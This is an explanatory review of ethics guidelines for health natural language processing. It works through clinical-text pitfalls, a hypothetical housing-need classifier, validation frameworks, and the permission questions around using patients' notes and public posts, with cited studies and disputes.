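# Ethics guidelines for health language technology, from data collection to deployment

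## What is health NLP, and what would show that an ethical safeguard works?

Health natural language processing (health NLP) is software that classifies, summarises or writes health-related text, or extracts information from it. The text may be a doctor's note, a patient's message to a clinic or a post about illness on a public forum. Hospitals use the software to find patients who qualify for a service, draft documents and search records that staff don't have time to read in full.

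Health NLP can also do harm. A system may expose what a patient told a doctor in confidence, overlook people who need help, reproduce a clinician's prejudice or add a false statement to a record. Many bodies have published ethical guidelines in response. Many of their recommendations are safeguards, meaning specific practices at one stage of the work, such as removing names from notes before training a model on them. Whether a safeguard works is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the text and the system it is applied to.

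### What clinical text contains

Part of a patient's record is coded data, such as a diagnosis code, a laboratory value or a date of birth, each in its own field with a fixed meaning. Clinical text is the free text that staff write during care, such as progress notes, discharge summaries and referral letters. It is nearly the only source for some facts. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict or generate text. Their models used clinical notes to identify 93.8% of patients with adverse social circumstances, compared with 2.0% captured by diagnosis codes.

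Notes hold this information because doctors write about patients' lives. Suresh, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Patient's Lifeworld*, read 570 admission notes from a US teaching hospital and found personal details in 60% of them, most often about family, work or where the patient lived. One note read "homeless for about 3 months, has had difficulty finding a shelter". A code for homelessness would leave out how long the patient had been homeless and the difficulty finding a shelter.

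Many of these details are about people other than the patient. The same notes mention a daughter, her children and a fiancé in the army, none of whom had a say in what the doctor wrote. Mental health staff interviewed for *Impact on patient-provider relationship and documentation practices* (2022) described keeping relatives unidentifiable, for instance by writing that abuse happened "in the family" without saying which relative did it.

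Clinical notes also contain clinicians' opinions. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (2025) reports a search of 13 million notes for wording that casts doubt on what the patient said. Only 0.82% of the notes contained such wording, but that is more than 106,000 notes, and a model trained on them can learn the doubt they express.

Doctors use abbreviations when they are short of time. "RA" can mean rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium or room air, as Kugic, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives*, and some abbreviations are used only within one institution. A model that has learned one hospital's abbreviations may therefore misread another's.

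Clinicians also copy text from elsewhere in the record. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, studied intensive-care notes at one US academic hospital. Half of the text in notes by resident doctors (those still in specialist training) was copied, and the share rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 notes against orders, test reports and medication records, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Most errors were omissions, and about one in nine was a statement that was no longer true. The study covered one unit and relied on one reviewer, but copying is widespread. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022) found that more than half of the text in over 100 million notes was duplicated. Copying can leave "currently homeless" in a record long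 after the patient has found a flat, and can make one remark repeated five times look like five separate observations.

Clinical notes also leave out information. Šuster, Tulkens and Daelemans (2017) warned in *A Short Review of Ethical Challenges in Clinical Natural Language Processing* that a system's failure to find something in a note is not evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

### Three kinds of system

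*HealthcareNLP*, a tutorial by Han, Rayson and colleagues (2026), lists health NLP tasks ranging from spotting drug names to translating letters for patients. Most are forms of extraction, classification or generation.

Extraction pulls specified information out of text, such as a drug and its dose, or the sentence in which a patient mentions an eviction. Classification assigns a note or a patient to a category. Stanford's hospitals, for example, run a system called ChatEHR that screens records for patients who might be suited to hospice care. Generation produces new text. In a ten-week pilot that Stanford (2026) described, 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received an email every morning with AI-drafted discharge summaries for their patients.

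An extractor or classifier can miss a case or flag a false one, and a team with a set of correct answers can count both errors. A generator can instead write a fluent paragraph that contains a wrong date. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) estimated the errors in 719 summaries that clinicians had requested from ChatEHR. The average summary contained 2.33 claims that the record did not support, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had one such claim or none. Generated content that the source record does not support is usually called hallucination, though Shah and colleagues use the word only for claims with no basis in the record.

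Developers used to build extractors and classifiers either by writing rules by hand, which are easy to inspect but miss a lot, or by training a model on many labelled examples. A general language model can now do all three jobs. To switch between them, developers mainly change the prompt, the written instructions given to the model with the patient's notes.

### An invented model and a real one

A hospital might build a model that reads each patient's notes and flags a possible housing need, so that a social worker can see the patient before they go home. This classifier outputs only a yes or no for each patient, but it raises almost every ethical difficulty in health NLP.

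The example is invented but realistic. Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, tested language models on finding housing instability in notes. Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, a safety-net hospital (one that serves communities with few other sources of care), uses a broader system. Raths (2026), in *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine*, reported in December that the system searches both coded data and notes for 22 kinds of social and behavioural need. Social workers review the assessments and suggested services before any recommendation reaches a patient. The system can also help fill in referral forms, about 20 so far, so it is partly a generator.

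Work on an earlier prototype at the same hospital shows why people would want such a tool. In *When the Domain Expert Has No Time*, Kothari, Vossler and colleagues (2025) found that 23 social workers together spent more than 300 hours a week reading charts before meeting their patients.

### The pipeline, from problem to monitoring

The work runs through a sequence of stages, the pipeline, and the housing model has to pass through all of them.

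Someone first chooses the problem. For the housing model, they must decide what counts as a need (a night in a shelter, a month behind on rent, sleeping on a cousin's sofa) and what will happen when the model flags one. The team then chooses which notes to use, from which patients and which years. If it takes only notes from hospital wards, people who never get past the emergency department will be missing from every later stage. The team must also protect the data, for example by de-identification, which means removing or replacing details that could show whom a record is about. Thorough removal of place names may also remove the name of a shelter, which may have been the note's only clue to a housing need.

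Next comes annotation, in which people or another model read a sample of notes and mark which ones show a housing need. The labels that the team treats as correct are called the reference standard. Suppose the annotators count the cousin's sofa as housing. The model learns to do the same in training. In validation, the team scores the model against labels by the same annotators, so the mistake is counted as correct and neither stage would reveal it.

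The model may memorise specific passages during training and later reveal them. Internal validation tests the model on held-out notes from the same source as the training data, while external validation uses notes from another hospital, population or period. Once the model is in use, the hospital decides who sees the flag, what they should do about it and whether they can overrule it. The last stage is monitoring, which checks whether the model still performs as it did, since notes, patients and software all change. A change that alters performance is called drift.

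Early decisions limit later ones because each stage can use only what the previous stage passes on. Monitoring can show that the housing model misses people in the emergency department, but it cannot supply the notes that the team left out two years earlier. The San Francisco prototype had similar limits from the start. Kothari and colleagues found that the hardest part was specifying what information the system should show. The social workers didn't write down their chart reviews, so the team had no examples for training a model or tuning its prompts automatically. Limits on validation also changed the earlier decision about what the system should look for. The team had wanted it to identify violence between partners or family members, but the available annotators lacked the professional experience to judge those cases. Because the team could not validate that category, they widened it to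 "safety concerns" of any degree.

The developers of that prototype also skipped a stage: they sent notes to GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, and worked only on the prompts. The final version's extractions agreed with human annotators 89% of the time overall and 85% of the time for housing, close to the annotators' agreement with one another (89% and 88%). Stanford takes a similar approach at larger scale with ChatEHR, which uses models from several vendors.

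Ethical questions about training still apply when a hospital uses a vendor's model this way. The vendor has already decided what text the model learned from, with whose permission, and with what protection against memorisation, and the hospital can do little except ask about those decisions. The hospital remains responsible for the prompt, the test set, the validation and the monitoring. It also has to respond when the vendor changes or retires the model. Shah and colleagues rerun their tests whenever that happens.

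### Four tests for a safeguard

Guidelines include safeguards for each of these stages. Readers can use four questions to tell which safeguards are backed by evidence and which only sound sensible.

1. Does the harm it targets occur? A measurement, a documented incident or a successful attack counts as evidence. A plausible story does not. Errors in copied text pass this test, since Grattan and colleagues went and found them.
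2. Does the safeguard improve something measurable in a test? This calls for a comparison with and without it: fewer names left in the notes, say, or fewer missed patients on held-out data.
3. Does it improve what happens in care? A correct output may change nothing. Clinicians who gave feedback on ChatEHR's hospice flags agreed with 81% of them, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed went on to a referral for inpatient hospice care. Some patients will have had good reasons not to go, so the other 80% are not all failures. Still, accuracy alone would have given no hint of the gap. In San Francisco the team is still developing the follow-up that would show whether referrals lead to successful help.
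4. Do people carry it out in practice? ChatEHR has buttons with which users can report a bad answer. Roughly 5% of users give feedback.

It is tempting to treat a pass on the second question as a likely pass on the third. Suppose the hospital with the housing model adopts a common-sense safeguard: no tool goes live until it scores well on notes that experts have labelled. SODA, an extraction tool from the University of Florida, would get through easily. Its developers had reported F1 scores above 0.90 on such notes. F1 combines precision (the share of a tool's findings that are right) with sensitivity (the share of true cases that it finds):

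F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, ran the system, SODA, on a year of routine notes for 414 patients who had also answered a confidential survey. In the survey, 22 patients reported unstable housing. SODA flagged none of the 414 for it. Its accuracy for housing was still 94.7%, because the other 392 patients had reported no housing problem and SODA was right not to flag them. Nobody was using SODA to guide these patients' care, but if clinicians had relied on it to decide who needed a social worker for housing, they would not have sent one to any of the 22.

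Twenty-two is a small number, and the survey is not a definitive record of who needed housing. The hospital's own questionnaire identified 29 of the same 414 patients, and only three people appeared in both groups. It is also unclear whether the software was responsible for most of the misses. Wang and colleagues reviewed 60 cases, across six kinds of need, in which a patient had reported a problem and SODA had found nothing. In only four did the note clearly mention the topic. For a third of the cases, the note they retrieved was too short to judge, so the review cannot give a precise breakdown of the other causes. In others, the patient had given the clinic one answer and the survey another, which better extraction would not fix. They suggest screening patients directly as well as reading their notes, and following up where the two disagree. For the housing model, that would mean revisiting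 the choice of data.

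## Who has written guidelines, and what do they ask for at each stage?

A hospital seeking ethical advice on its housing model could choose from dozens of documents. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) found 46 frameworks for evaluating clinical AI or reporting studies of it. Clinical text has its own guidance, and one of the early papers began with a complaint about access to data.

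### From a list of problems to a pipeline

In 2017 Šuster and colleagues blamed strict rules on access to records for slow progress in clinical NLP, and they described the drawbacks of the usual protections. Asking every patient for consent skews the data towards the kind of people who agree, and removing identifying details makes notes less useful. They also warned of dual use, in which a tool built for care is used for another purpose, such as analysing notes to decide whether someone is insurable or employable. Their paper is organised by problem, so a team has to work out for itself at which stage each one will arise.

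*Identifying Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Healthcare Applications* (Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner, 2020) arranges ethical questions along a pipeline that runs from conception through development, calibration and implementation to oversight. It covers machine learning in health generally. During calibration, the developer decides which errors to accept. If the housing model gives each patient a score, somebody has to choose the score at which a social worker gets a call. A low cut-off finds more people who need help but also sends social workers to more people who don't. Char and colleagues regard this choice as a value judgement. A better model would still require it, because it would still make some errors of both kinds.

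They also want developers to declare what a system is for, whether it advises or acts alone, whether it keeps learning after release, and who has a financial interest in it. They say the framework helps people spot ethical questions but doesn't settle them or assign responsibilities.

In *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) built a similar pipeline around justice between groups and left consent and privacy to others. Their stages are problem selection, data collection, outcome definition, algorithm development and what follows deployment. Outcome definition means choosing what the model will predict. One model that allocated places on a care-management programme predicted future healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, and it passed over Black patients who were about as sick as white patients who got places. Spending depends on access to care as well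 as on illness, so a model can predict costs accurately and still misjudge need. The housing model would have a similar fault if the team trained it to predict past referrals to a social worker, because it would learn which people staff used to notice.

Bear Don't Walk, Reyes Nieva and colleagues (2022), in *A scoping review of ethics considerations in clinical natural language processing*, applied a pipeline to research on clinical text. They screened 1,162 articles and kept 22. The number is small partly because they accepted only studies of English text that measured bias, so it isn't a count of all ethical work in the field. They then recorded which stages each study had discussed in ethical terms, and a study could count under several:

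- 17 examined the researchers' own choices and assumptions, a stage that Bear Don't Walk and colleagues call critique;
- 14 dealt with the algorithm;
- 12 dealt with the data;
- 2 dealt with design, where a team decides what to study and whom to consult.

None of the 22 studies reported involving patients in the design, though one consulted home healthcare nurses. Eight studies measured bias in models, but their results are hard to compare because they used 13 measures with little overlap.

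There was also little guidance for particular uses of health NLP. *Recommended practices and ethical considerations for natural language processing‐assisted observational research* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) noted that researchers who use NLP to extract data from records had no standard reporting guideline. *Natural Language Processing in Clinical Research Recruitment*, a review of tools that find patients for studies, found that published papers stress accuracy and efficiency and often overlook ethics. It calls for expert panels to start with the disputed questions, such as when training data requires consent.

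### Choosing what to predict

*Introducing ELLIPS* (Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues, 2024) presents a more concrete toolkit, for researchers who use language models to try to infer psychiatric conditions from the way people speak or write. It takes autonomy, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice from the Belmont Report, a US statement of research ethics first drafted in 1978, and adds responsible scientific inference, credit allocation, transparency and social responsibility. It turns these seven principles into questions about six decisions: what to predict, what data to train on, what kind of model to use, how to test it, what to share and how to deploy it.

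The first decision shows why they treat technical choices as ethical ones. Most studies train a model to separate people who have one clear diagnosis from people who have no psychiatric condition, but clinicians usually have to tell several possible conditions apart. Rocca and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models reached F1 scores of up to 0.9 on the easier task and no higher than 0.5 on the realistic one. Reporting only the first score would mislead clinicians about what the model could do for them.

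Rocca and colleagues use autism as an example. They suggest that a model might do more good by detecting traits such as anxiety or poor attention, which take clinicians a long time to assess, than by predicting the diagnosis. They also advise asking autistic people what would help them, and warn that an employer could use a diagnostic model to screen job applicants. The example makes the questions easier to apply, but Rocca and colleagues devised it themselves, and no comparison yet shows that teams using ELLIPS build better models than teams without it.

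### What the guidelines ask for now

Much of the recent work merges existing guidelines. *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)* (Chew and Ngiam, 2026) combines 30 frameworks into one table. The table covers four stages (design, development, deployment and postdeployment) and three domains (ethics, technical work and epidemiological methods, meaning the design of studies in patients). Teams using it must consider every item and justify any they skip.

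Putting the domains side by side is useful because an ethical aim such as fairness often depends on a statistical requirement. Chew and Ngiam repeat a rule that a validation study should include at least 100 people who have the outcome. The real-world test of SODA, the extraction tool that flagged nobody for unstable housing, had 22. A hospital would need a much larger study to learn whether its model misses some groups more than others.

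Chew and Ngiam's 30 sources include the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health. The WHO has since issued separate guidance for governments, developers and health services on large multimodal models, which can take in images or sound as well as text. Another source is FUTURE-AI, named for its six principles of fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. It started in medical imaging, and its 2025 version covers healthcare AI in general. Other guidance comes from bodies with some authority over the people doing the work, such as the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose checklist researchers complete when they submit papers.

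The table below sets the recurring recommendations against the stages of the pipeline.

| Stage | Recommendations that recur | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | State what the system is for, and involve the people it will affect | Char and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Bear Don't Walk and colleagues; Rocca and colleagues; Chew and Ngiam |
| Obtaining data | Deal with consent, and record whom the data leaves out | On consent: Šuster and colleagues; Rocca and colleagues. On gaps: Chen and colleagues; Rocca and colleagues; Chew and Ngiam |
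| Protecting data | Keep patients' information confidential, and control access to it | Šuster and colleagues; Rocca and colleagues; Chew and Ngiam |
| Labelling | Define the label, and check that it captures what matters for care | Chen and colleagues; Rocca and colleagues; Chew and Ngiam |
| Training | Choose a design whose output people can interpret | Char and colleagues; Rocca and colleagues; Chew and Ngiam; FUTURE-AI |
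| Validation | Test on patients like those the system will serve, and report results by group | Char and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Rocca and colleagues; Chew and Ngiam |
| Use in care | Tell users what the system does and where it fails | Char and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Rocca and colleagues; Chew and Ngiam |
| Monitoring | Recheck accuracy after release, and act when it falls | Char and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Chew and Ngiam; FUTURE-AI |

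Most of these recommendations cover what a team should consider but not how much is enough. For instance, Char and colleagues ask for equivalent accuracy across patient groups but don't say how close counts as equivalent. Chew and Ngiam say their table lists necessary steps without explaining how to carry them out, and they recommend it more as training material than as a quality standard. They also acknowledge that it doesn't fully cover systems that generate text, and refer developers of those systems to more specific guidance such as TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for reporting studies of language models.

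### Recommendations that pull against each other

A hospital that wants to know whether its housing model misses more Black patients than white patients needs to know each patient's race. Chen and colleagues point out that Canada and France do not record race or ethnicity in their national health databases, so those databases cannot be used to study racial disparities. The principle of data minimisation, however, is a reason not to record race. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as Šuster and colleagues summarise it, an organisation should keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as necessary. The hospital could argue that testing for fairness is such a purpose, but it would then have to collect and protect a sensitive fact about every patient.

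The conflict is greater when patients have chosen not to disclose something. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues describe studies that searched notes for signs that a patient was lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender. The researchers wanted to make these patients visible in research that had ignored them. But some patients withhold this information because they fear discrimination, and none of the studies discussed the risks of making them visible.

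One partial solution is for the hospital to keep race in a file that only the testers see and leave it out of the model's inputs. That would avoid the problem with a score Chen and colleagues discuss, which lowered Black and Hispanic women's estimated chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean because of their race. It would not help patients who never wanted to disclose their race. Chen and colleagues list when to use sensitive attributes, if ever, as an open question.

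Minimisation also conflicts with machine learning's need for large amounts of data. Chew and Ngiam say that larger datasets are generally better, but that teams must balance size against minimisation. They offer one practical aid, the learning curve, which plots a model's performance against the amount of training data. If the housing model stops improving after 5,000 notes, the team has little reason to ask for 50,000.

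Guideline writers disagree more openly about explainability. Char and colleagues hold that machine learning in medicine must have an explainable architecture, close to the way physicians reason. Chew and Ngiam want teams to strive for explainability, but they also report the argument that refusing to use a well-validated black box may itself be unethical if it performs substantially better than any transparent model. Read strictly, the rule from Char and colleagues would probably stop a hospital from building its housing model on a vendor's language model, because such models are neural networks, which can be opaque even to their designers. Abràmoff, one of Char's two coauthors, founded and runs a company that makes diagnostic AI, as their paper discloses, so he has a commercial interest in which designs count as acceptable. When a social worker checks a flag against the record, seeing the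 sentence that triggered it may well matter more than being able to inspect the network.

Openness raises a similar difficulty. Chew and Ngiam ask teams to share code and data with the community and to protect the same data from re-identification. Rocca and colleagues want other researchers to be able to test a model, but fear that an open model will reach people who would misuse it. They mention gated access, in which researchers have to apply, as a possible compromise.

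### How a guideline gets made

Guideline writers usually start with a literature synthesis, in which they collect existing recommendations, merge duplicates and sort the rest. Many then ask experts to assess the list. In a Delphi process, the organisers send a panel a questionnaire asking them to rate the items, show the members how the group answered, and ask them to rate the items again. Items that reach an agreed level of support go into the guideline.

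The summary by López Medina and colleagues shows that the effort put into developing guidelines varies a great deal. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for reporting trials of AI, drew on a literature review, two Delphi rounds with 103 participants, a consensus meeting of 31 people and a pilot of the checklist with 34. MINIMAR, a reporting standard from the same year, rests on expert opinion and a synthesis of older standards, with no consensus process. A workshop of researchers and other stakeholders in May 2020 led to a 20-item ethics checklist for digital health research in psychiatry.

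A Delphi process measures how far the invited people agree. This is useful because a broad panel will notice missing items and unclear wording. But a panel can also agree on an untested practice, and even sensible practices sometimes backfire. For example, keeping only patients with complete records can skew a dataset. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues describe a study that compared definitions of "complete" and found that the stricter the definition, the older, sicker and more female the remaining patients were. A hospital that filtered its notes this way could lose many of the people its housing model is for, because people without a fixed address may well have gaps in their records.

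Agreement between guidelines is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their writers borrow from one another. One 30-item checklist from 2021 draws on MINIMAR and CONSORT-AI, among others. Chew and Ngiam cite seven sources for their advice on explainability, which shows that many people give this advice. Testing whether explanations help would require comparing clinicians who get them with clinicians who don't.

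Chew and Ngiam acknowledge that nobody has tested ETEPAI in real use, and they did not assess the quality of the 30 frameworks behind it. They expect it to do about as well as robustly tested frameworks. They propose running a Delphi study, piloting ETEPAI to collect feedback on whether teams find it practical, and applying it to published studies. All three would be useful, but none would show whether patients fare better when developers follow ETEPAI.

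### How much testing do the frameworks demand?

López Medina and colleagues examined what each framework requires before a developer can claim that a system works. They rated a framework as complete if it called for external validation and addressed the design of the study that supplied the outside data. They rated it as partial if it stated the need for external validation but did not address the study design, and as inadequate if it allowed internal validation alone. Only 11.4% of the frameworks, about five, were complete.

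A partial framework would let developers test the housing model on notes from any second hospital, even one that supplied notes only for patients whom social workers had already seen. Those notes would probably discuss housing at length, which would make the model look better than it is.

Coverage of ethics was uneven too. López Medina and colleagues scored the frameworks against ten UNESCO principles. Five frameworks reached at least 80% of the possible score, and four fell below 10%. About 70% of the frameworks covered transparency and explanation, but only 24.4% covered human oversight.

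The 11.4% figure is harsh on some of these documents. The 46 include a general ethics framework for a "Good AI Society" and a primer on AI in dermatology, neither of which was meant to specify a validation study. Reporting guidelines, which make up much of the list, are mainly meant to make researchers disclose what they did. López Medina and colleagues also graded only the documents, so their figure shows how few frameworks require strong testing of AI systems, but not whether following even the best five makes a system safer.

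### Guidance that comes before the evidence

Hospitals are already using these systems, so waiting for trials of each safeguard would leave the first patients unprotected. In 2020, Char and colleagues criticized the reactive, piecemeal way people were identifying ethical problems and argued for a systematic search in advance. Some faults are easy enough to foresee. Chen and colleagues describe models that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because the hospital had treated people with asthma more aggressively, which improved their chances. Developers don't need a trial to justify asking how past treatment shaped the data, and asking can catch this mistake before anyone relies on the model.

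Some recommendations don't depend on a measurable benefit. Telling patients that software reads their notes treats them with respect, so a hospital would have a reason to do it even if a study found no effect on their health.

The reply is less convincing for safeguards meant to produce a result, such as explanations that are supposed to help clinicians catch errors. These take staff time and may give false reassurance. They can also fail as earlier medical software has. Char and colleagues note that computer-aided reading of mammograms and heart tracings looked accurate in early studies, but later evaluations in practice found no benefit and some possible harm. A hospital can reasonably adopt such a safeguard before there is evidence that it works if it writes down what the safeguard should change and then checks whether that changed.

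## Whose words may be used, and on what permission?

The hospital with the housing model needs several thousand notes that staff wrote to care for patients, not to train software. The patient, or a body that decides on the patient's behalf, gives permission to use a note, and nobody asks the relatives it mentions.

### Ways to obtain clinical text

The most familiar form of permission is individual consent, in which researchers tell each patient why they want the text and who will read it, and use it only if the patient agrees. Skorburg and Friesen (2020), in *Ethical issues in text mining for mental health*, point out that researchers can reuse and recombine text almost without limit. When a clinician types a note, it is therefore often practically impossible to tell the patient what people may later do with it.

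Under broad consent, patients agree to research in general. An organisation can combine this with an opt-out and use the records of everyone who hasn't objected. Researchers can also seek a waiver from an ethics board (an institutional review board in the United States), which lets them use existing records without asking the patients.

In the UK, consent is only one lawful basis for using health records in research. Another is a "task in the public interest", as Fitzpatrick, Dobson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding Views Around the Creation of a Consented, Donated Databank*. An organisation that relies on public interest must de-identify the text before sharing it outside the clinical setting. *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'* (Rogers, Baldwin and Leins, 2021), a proposed checklist for using language data, sets out the principles of the General Data Protection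 Regulation. Organisations may not use personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose they collected it for, but the regulation treats scientific research as compatible, subject to safeguards. People still have a right to know what is happening to their data.

The remaining route is a donated databank, a shared collection of notes from patients who have each agreed to contribute.

Published papers often leave unclear what permission researchers had to use the data. *Natural Language Processing in Clinical Research Recruitment* covers 28 studies that trained models on patient data to help find participants for trials. Six reported consent, eight reported a waiver and five used public de-identified datasets. The other nine gave no information about consent, though three of them mentioned de-identification. Some of the nine may well have had approval without reporting it, but readers can't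 tell whether they did.

### General consent at a children's centre

Several of these permissions can work together, as they did at KidsAbility, a rehabilitation centre for children in Ontario. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* (DiMaio, Tuinstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns therapists' rough notes into draft progress notes. The team trained it on the centre's old records, and a university ethics board approved this without requiring new consent. Families had already given general consent to research that complied with the province's health privacy law. Parents could refuse research use when they signed the centre's privacy policy. Few did, and the team excluded their children's data.

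The centre removed linked details such as names, ages and locations before the researchers saw the notes, and software redacted names and ages in the text itself. The notes stayed on servers the centre had authorised.

This arrangement is fairly strong, partly because the centre's notes are used to help its own therapists write more notes, which is close to their original use. The small number of refusals is harder to interpret. Parents may have been content, or they may have signed a privacy policy without reading it. The oldest notes date from 2012, when nobody could have described this kind of model to a parent. Some of the children, whose parents agreed on their behalf, will be adults by now.

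### What people say when someone asks them

In 2018 a citizens' jury in Brighton considered whether the National Health Service (NHS) should share free text from medical records for research. Ford, Oswald and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* The organisers picked 18 people from 227 applicants to match England's population on gender, age, ethnicity and education, and to reflect the range of public opinion on sharing records. Over three days the jurors tried anonymising a record and questioned seven expert witnesses, including one who argued for sharing and one who argued for caution. They then voted anonymously on an invented case in which a university wanted records from a GP practice and a mental health trust.

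| Should the practice or trust release this? | Yes | Only if patients can opt out | Only if patients opt in | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded data about diabetes | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Free text about diabetes | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Free text about hearing voices or hallucinations | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Free text made the jurors more cautious, but they asked for an opt-out rather than refusing. They were no more cautious when the text concerned mental health, which is surprising because people in earlier studies had rated it as especially sensitive. Of the five ways of processing text the jurors considered, only one had the support of all 18. In that method, which is the closest of the five to building the housing model, people label anonymised notes and developers use the labels to train a program that codes other records.

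They worried mainly that patients don't know how organisations use their data, that de-identification is imperfect, and that people who think their records are unsafe may withhold information from their doctors. They wanted patients to receive clear information and an easy way to opt out, and suggested giving patients seats on ethics boards.

Ford and colleagues conclude that a well-informed public is likely to support sharing text, but 18 people is a small sample for that conclusion. On a general question about sharing records, seven jurors became more willing and five became less willing. Tully (2018) reported two earlier UK juries on health records, in which 17 people moved towards wider sharing and only two towards more patient control. Three Brighton jurors thought the information favoured sharing, and none thought it favoured privacy. The organisers also left out commercial uses, so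 the vote doesn't show what the jurors would think of a hospital sending notes to a software company.

In March 2022, Fitzpatrick and colleagues held online focus groups that asked directly about commercial access. The 61 participants were 24 patients and members of the public, 10 clinicians, 14 specialists in data governance or research ethics, and 13 NLP researchers. Under the proposal they discussed, patients would donate their notes to a databank. Researchers outside the NHS would develop tools on the donated text and then run them on other patients' records inside the NHS. Consent would therefore cover only the training, not the use of the finished tools on the notes of people who had never donated.

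All four groups liked the idea but attached conditions. They wanted a clearly stated purpose, and most favoured an independent committee to review applications for access. Patients generally opposed giving technology and drug companies access, while the other groups were more open to it if the public got a fair return. Participants considered insurers, lawyers and government organisations unsuitable. Patients also thought more people would donate if they could choose which data to give. The governance specialists replied that a promise to withhold sensitive information would probably be impossible to keep, and that breaking it would damage trust.

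The enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, because the patients had to know something about free-text research to take part. The forms people filled in beforehand are more revealing. Of the 17 patients and members of the public who answered, 13 felt comfortable donating their own data and three felt uncomfortable. Only five NLP researchers answered, but four weren't sure they would donate.

More recent work suggests that people care a lot about who wants to use their data. *Data, dialogue, and design* describes a patient involvement event about NLP on cancer notes, where many contributors accepted less anonymisation if they trusted the researchers and the purpose. One contributor wanted the explanation kept to "research to improve future patient care", which is far less than the Brighton jurors had asked for. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy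 cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some patients saw no need for consent before AI analysed their data, some preferred a single broad consent, and others wanted to be asked every time. Participants worried more about consent when their information might go to third parties than when their own care team used it.

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) found that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them when it is using AI in their care. The finding doesn't show how many would want to be told that a model had been trained on their medical notes.

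### When the permission is disputed

The largest recent dispute was over Foresight, a model that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that Foresight used Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. Researchers trained it on de-identified, coded records from about 57 million people in England, but the dispute could easily have been about clinical notes.

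According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the project went through rigorous approval with members of the public involved, and neither the data nor the model left a secure environment. Each GP practice is the legal controller of its patients' records, so it decides how to share them and is accountable for the decision, as Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*. GPs had supplied data for Covid-19 research, and a joint committee of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and another doctors' organisation objected to its use for a different purpose, saying that nobody had told the committee the data was being used to train an AI model. The RCGP (2025) said that the committee had called for a pause and wanted NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project in June 2025, as Digital Health's *AI project to predict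 health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported, and its own page still listed the project as paused in mid-July.

NHS England describes Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes following the pandemic. The main question is whether that counts as Covid research, and the answer doesn't depend on how secure the data is. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the regulator that NHS England could not show it had met its own obligations when it decided to use the data. NHS England also says the researchers hope to add clinicians' notes and use the model beyond Covid-related work. Both steps would stretch the original permission further.

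In the United States, these arguments are reaching the courts. In November 2026, Van Alstin reported in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* on a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. The plaintiffs allege that the hospital let Abridge, whose software records and transcribes appointments, use the recordings to improve its products without proper consent from parents. The hospital strongly disputes this. If the allegations are true, a company used what families said to develop its products, which is the use that patients in Fitzpatrick and colleagues' study liked least.

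### Posts that anyone can read

Developers who can't get clinical notes often use text from the internet instead. In a 2026 review of mental health prediction, 66.2% of studies used posts from social media or forums. US ethics boards can exempt research on publicly available data from full review, but an exemption doesn't necessarily mean that public posts can be used without permission.

*Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research* (Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze, 2017) gives reasons not to assume that public posts are free to use. It cites focus groups in which many Twitter users expected some privacy even though their posts were public. The users didn't realize how long posts last, how far they spread or what software can extract from them. Specialists also disagree about the rules. One anonymous reviewer of the paper thought that a dataset containing account names might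 not qualify for an exemption from ethics review, while another thought that research on public posts alone didn't involve human subjects at all.

Benton and colleagues recommend the following steps, to be adjusted to the risk of each study:

- Apply to the ethics board even when an exemption seems likely, because the board has to grant it.
- Get informed consent where possible. Where millions of accounts make that unworkable, publish a statement of what the team collects and why, and let people opt out by giving their account name.
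- Store any labels, such as "probably depressed", separately from the posts, and link the two with an anonymous code.
- Remove identifying details from posts before showing them in public.
- Go back to the board before contacting users or changing what they see.

The opt-out is the weakest of these forms of permission, because someone who posted about an eviction is unlikely to come across a research group's website and ask to be removed.

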